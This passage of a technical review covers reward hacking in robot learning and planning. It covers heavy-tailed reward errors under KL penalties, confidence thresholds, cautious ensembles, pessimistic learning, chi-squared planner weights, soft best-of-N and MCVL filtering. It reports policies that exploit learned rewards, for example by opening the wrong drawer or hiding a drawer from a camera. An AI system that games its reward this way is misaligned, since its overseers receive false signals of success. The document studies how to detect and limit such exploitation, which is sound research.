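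Suppose the reward's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the reference policy. An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million rollouts. If the optimized policy produces such errors in 1% of its rollouts, the average learned reward rises by about 20, at a divergence of only 0.08 from the reference policy. Producing errors above a million once in 100,000 rollouts gives the same increase at a divergence of 0.00015. The learned reward can therefore rise by any amount while the policy stays almost unchanged and its true return hardly improves.

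This trick requires a large divergence when errors are light-tailed. For example, if the error exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the share of errors above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward but requires a divergence of 9.9. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true return grow without limit.

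In tests of two language reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed. One model was also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best input found 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 in reward at a divergence of 13.35. Training also may not find the policies that the theorem proves exist.

A bounded reward prevents one extreme score from dominating the average. Robometer's probability of success, for example, can't exceed 1. Rewards based on log-odds, or on a score with no upper limit, lack this protection. But *CriticHack* shows that a bounded reward is not enough. Robometer's errors depended on what the robot did, and it consistently overrated opening the wrong drawer.

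A post on the same result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that a cap on how much more likely the policy can make any action still works when errors are heavy-tailed. If a behavior can become at most ten times as common, a one-in-a-million failure can rise to at most ten in a million. Such a cap does little to prevent common failures. Even if no behavior could become more than twice as common, the wrong-object failures in *CriticHack* could rise from 14% to 28%.

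### Accepting only confident successes

A designer can also make the reward harder to earn. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved the general-purpose policy π0.5 using a *world model*, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took given actions. In each of two rounds, they collected 50 real rollouts per type of task and generated 500 more with the world model. They then trained the policy to imitate the real successes and the generated rollouts that a vision-language model classified as successful.

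When the vision-language model answered "yes" or "no" directly, it accepted too many failures. The team therefore counted a rollout as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared the two criteria on 40 rollouts labelled by hand:

| Criterion | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
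| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The stricter criterion reduced failures from 35% of the accepted rollouts to 17%, but it also rejected more than half of the real successes. Losing those successes matters less when the world model can generate more rollouts. After two rounds, average success on five types of task had risen from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated only real successes. The experiments did not include a policy trained on the direct answers, so they don't show how much the threshold contributed.

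Imitating accepted rollouts is a limited form of optimization. If the judge accepts a share $A$ of rollouts, perfect imitation can make any behavior at most $1/A$ times as common in one round. If it accepts 12 of 40, this limit is about 3.3.

A threshold helps only if failures tend to get less confident scores than successes. In *CriticHack*, the opposite was true for the second starting policy and the policies trained from it. Wrong-object failures made up 61% of the 256 rollouts that Robometer scored highest, 64% of the top 64, and 81% of the top 16. A stricter threshold would therefore have admitted a higher proportion of failures.

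Huang and colleagues combine a threshold with a limit on how often the robot can collect the reward. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of behaviors that correctly follow instructions, such as 90%, would pass. The robot receives a reward of 1 the first time it passes and nothing afterwards. This removes the incentive to reach a false success early and keep collecting reward for it. But the threshold is based only on correct behavior, so it doesn't guarantee a low rate of false positives.

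### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The cautious ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same labels from different random starting parameters. Its score is their average score minus one standard deviation. If five networks score a plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the average is 3 and the cautious score is about 1.6. If all five score it at 3, the cautious score is also 3.

This assumes that the networks disagree where they are wrong. That is plausible in unfamiliar situations, where the labels don't determine how each network extrapolates, but networks trained on the same labels also share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose compared the disagreement among five networks with the networks' actual errors on the planner's options and found that it understated the errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

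*Pessimistic offline learning* applies the same idea to a policy that learns from recorded rollouts without further practice. Let $b(x)$ be an upper limit on the reward's error for behavior $x$, larger where the recordings contain fewer examples. The policy maximizes $\hat r(x) - b(x)$ instead of $\hat r(x)$. If the limit holds everywhere, the true return of the resulting policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r - b] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\hat r - b] \ge J(\pi^*) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[b],$$

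where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The middle step holds because $\pi$ maximizes the cautious reward. The loss depends only on the uncertainty about good behavior, so the recordings don't have to cover every possible exploit. This is why discounting poorly covered actions worked in the four-action example of Zhu and colleagues.

Suppose opening the middle drawer scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and hiding it scores 1.1 with an uncertainty of 0.6. Pessimism subtracts the uncertainty from each score, leaving 0.7 and 0.5, so the robot opens the drawer. The guarantee fails if the uncertainty estimate $b$ is too small. For example, if the recordings contain many wrong-drawer rollouts that the labels or the network consistently overrate, the estimated uncertainty for those rollouts will be low and their scores will stay high.

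### The gain a planner can guarantee

Bakshi and Bose worked out how cautious a planner should be if it knows only how large the reward's errors tend to be. Suppose it draws $N$ plans with learned returns $\hat J_i$ and true returns $J_i$, and let $e_i = \hat J_i - J_i$ be the errors. Starting from equal weights, it multiplies the weight of plan $i$ by $w_i$, where these factors average 1. The predicted gain is

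$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)\hat J_i ,$$

and the true gain $\Delta$ is the same sum with $J_i$. The difference between them is

$$\hat\Delta - \Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)(e_i - \bar e) \le \sigma_e\, s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2} .$$

Subtracting the average error $\bar e$ changes nothing, because the values $w_i - 1$ add up to zero. The bound then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the errors. The square of $s$ is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the planner's weights are from equal.

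If the errors have a spread of at most $\sigma$, the planner can guarantee a gain of $\hat\Delta - \sigma s$. The same inequality limits the predicted gain to $\sigma_{\hat J}\, s$, where $\sigma_{\hat J}$ is the spread of the scores, so the guarantee can't exceed

$$(\sigma_{\hat J} - \sigma)\, s .$$

Once the errors may be as spread out as the scores themselves, the planner can't guarantee any gain, and the rule is to keep equal weights. If $\sigma$ is smaller, the best guarantee comes from

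$$w_i = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \lambda s = \sigma ,$$

where $c$ keeps the average factor at 1. These are called $\chi^2$ weights. They increase in proportion to the score above a cutoff, while the usual MPPI weights increase exponentially. The planner can find the right temperature $\lambda$ from its own weights at every step.

Suppose four plans have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a spread of 1.12, and the errors have a spread of 0.91. The rule gives the plans 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the weight. The predicted gain is 1.0 and the distance $s$ is 0.91, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.17. Choosing only the top plan raises the predicted gain to 1.5 but also raises the distance to 1.73, so the true return could fall by 0.08.

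The worst case is rare because it requires the largest errors to fall on exactly the plans that gain weight. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true spread of the errors, the rule never lost return over the next 20 steps in 2,042 test situations. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but its worst losses ranged from 1.6 to 8.0 standard deviations of plan return. A robot that plans at every step has many chances to encounter a situation that causes such a loss.

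### Estimating the errors from 100 ranked pairs

In practice nobody knows the true spread of the errors. The researchers estimate it from $\hat\rho$, the correlation that their check on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own plans gives, and set

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\hat J}\sqrt{1 - \hat\rho^2} .$$

$\sigma$ is the spread that remains in the scores after a straight-line fit to the true returns. With a correlation of 0.71, $\sigma$ is 71% of the scores' spread. With a correlation of 0.06, it is 99.8%, so the planner barely searches. If the correlation is zero or negative, the planner doesn't search at all.

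The formula also gives the reward accuracy needed for hard search to be safe in the worst case. The highest of 256 normally distributed scores is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, but choosing it alone risks an error of $16\sigma$. The predicted gain exceeds this risk only if $\sigma$ is below about 18% of the scores' standard deviation, which requires a correlation of about 0.98. The drawer reward trained on 500 synthetic labels had a correlation of 0.07.

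The ranked pairs reveal the reward's mistakes only if the person ranking them does not make the same ones. Suppose the true returns and the reward's errors both have a spread of 1 and are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the reward and the true returns is 0.71. If the person's own errors are independent of the reward's and have a spread of 0.5, the estimated correlation falls to 0.63 and the planner becomes more cautious. If the person instead makes the same errors as the reward at half the size, the estimate rises to 0.95, and the planner uses a spread less than half as large as the real one.

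This may be why the planner did badly when the researcher who labelled the training data also ranked the calibration pairs. The many ties also inflated the estimate. Correcting for the ties raised the return from 574 to 822 and the number of successful runs from 5 of 10 to all 10.

### No fix wins everywhere

The table compares the fixes under hard search, except for the last two rows, where the planner adapts its temperature. It gives the true return, with successful runs in parentheses.

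| Method | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| No fix | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| $\chi^2$ weights | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| $\chi^2$ weights on the ensemble's average | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
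| Automatic temperature | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated worst-case rule | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious ensemble helped a lot on the drawer task with synthetic labels but hardly at all elsewhere. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the networks disagreed about the unfamiliar corner the robot reached in that task. On the plate task, and with human labels, the planner instead seemed to exploit small errors that the networks shared.

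The calibrated rule did best in all three columns, but it had 100 pairs, ranked by their true returns, that the other methods lacked. With human labels, it never searched, so its return of 852 came from averaging the noisy plans with equal weights. The cloned policy did better without a planner in every column. For these tasks, the safest choice would have been not to optimize against the learned reward.

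On the walking robots, this caution led to lower scores than the automatic temperature did. On HalfCheetah, the calibrated rule scored 357, compared with 412 for the cloned policy, 521 for the automatic temperature and 980 for hard search with the true reward. On Hopper, it scored 539, above the cloned policy's 502 but below the automatic temperature's 569. The rule also lost some of the benefit of search on the window task, where even unrestrained search had helped. None of the fixes in the table raised the drawer return above the cloned policy's, whereas labelling the planner's own episodes and adding the cautious ensemble had done so.

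### Choosing among high-scoring actions at random

*Soft best-of-N* limits selection when a robot chooses among sampled actions. Instead of always executing the action with the highest score $\hat R_i$, it draws one with probability

$$p(i) = \frac{e^{\beta \hat R_i / \sigma_c}}{\sum_j e^{\beta \hat R_j / \sigma_c}} ,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the typical spread of the scores. Here a higher $\beta$ means harder selection. At $\beta = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. It assumes that several actions near the top are good, so that following the single highest score mainly adds the risk of choosing an overrated one.

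Khattar and colleagues tested four values of $\beta$ with 75 candidates in their 60 simulated cases. The table shows the setting they highlight for each type of error, and each result covers 600 episodes. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and violated a constraint in 10.3%.

| Verifier's error | $\beta$ | Safe completion, ordinary → soft | Violations, ordinary → soft |
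|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated arm not responsive enough | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Simulated arm too responsive | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Random position errors | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

The gains with the faulty arm models are modest, at 4 to 5 points, and somewhat uncertain because the researchers chose these settings after seeing the results on the same cases. No value of $\beta$ was best for every type of error, and the softest selection lost most of the verifier's benefit.

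The gains from soft selection may not all come from avoiding the verifier's errors. Soft selection with a faulty arm model completed more episodes safely than ordinary best-of-N with an accurate verifier (49.8%). The accurate verifier evaluates only five steps ahead, so always choosing the candidate it scores highest may also be a mistake.

The team also tried changing how much safety and task progress count in the score. In the hardest human-safety cases with the overactive arm, this raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 compared with soft selection under the original weights. But with the sluggish arm, it lowered safe completion across the evaluated cases from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%.

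### Filtering experience without a reference policy

Keeping a policy close to its starting point can also prevent it from learning the task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) examines when a penalty on distance from the starting policy can separate good behavior from exploitation. Suppose the starting policy, the desired policy and an exploiting policy have returns of 10, 20 and 100 under the learned reward, and the last two are at distances of 2 and 3 from the starting policy. The desired policy scores higher than the starting policy only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 5, and higher than the exploiting policy only if the penalty is above 80, so no single penalty makes the desired policy score highest.

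The researchers calculated these limits for three such policies in each of four small grid worlds. In one world, no penalty worked for any of the ten training seeds. In another, a penalty worked for 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on how they turned value estimates into policies and measured distance.

Their alternative, MCVL, decides which experiences an off-policy robot may learn from. It starts with data that contain no exploitation, and uses them to train a model of the reward and an estimate of future return. It then handles each new step of experience as follows:

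1. If the observed reward is close to what the reward model predicts, accept the step.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the current learner. Train one with the new step and the other without it, for the same number of updates.
3. Estimate the return of both resulting policies, using the reward model and return estimate as they were before the copies were trained.
4. Accept the step only if learning from it did not lower the estimated return.

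For example, if a faulty sensor suddenly produces a large bonus, the copy trained on that bonus starts to pursue it and neglects the task. The existing reward model gives that behavior a low value, so the robot discards the experience.

If each estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting a step can make the forecast policy at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the policy trained without it. The bound is $2\varepsilon$ because one estimate may be too high and the other too low. The guarantee covers one comparison at a time, so small losses could still add up.

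MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks with artificial bonuses. Training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. Freezing the first reward model worked as well as the true reward in five of the seven tasks, so much of the protection came from the initial data. The filter mattered when the first model contained errors, as in a grid world where freezing that model led to exploitation.

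MCVL's assumptions would be harder to meet with a learned visual reward. The drawer policy in *CriticHack* already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its rollouts, so its initial data would contain the failure unless someone removed those rollouts. A reward model trained on that data would learn to predict Robometer's high scores for the wrong drawer. The scores of new wrong-drawer rollouts would then match the model's predictions, and MCVL would accept the rollouts without comparing any policies. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when its evaluator already assigns high value to the exploit.

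Misleading images cause a similar problem. In a version of the tomato-watering world, MCVL avoided exploitation only when the researchers gave it a model that tracked the tomatoes' true state. A robot that hides a drawer from its only camera would need another sensor to track the drawer's true state.
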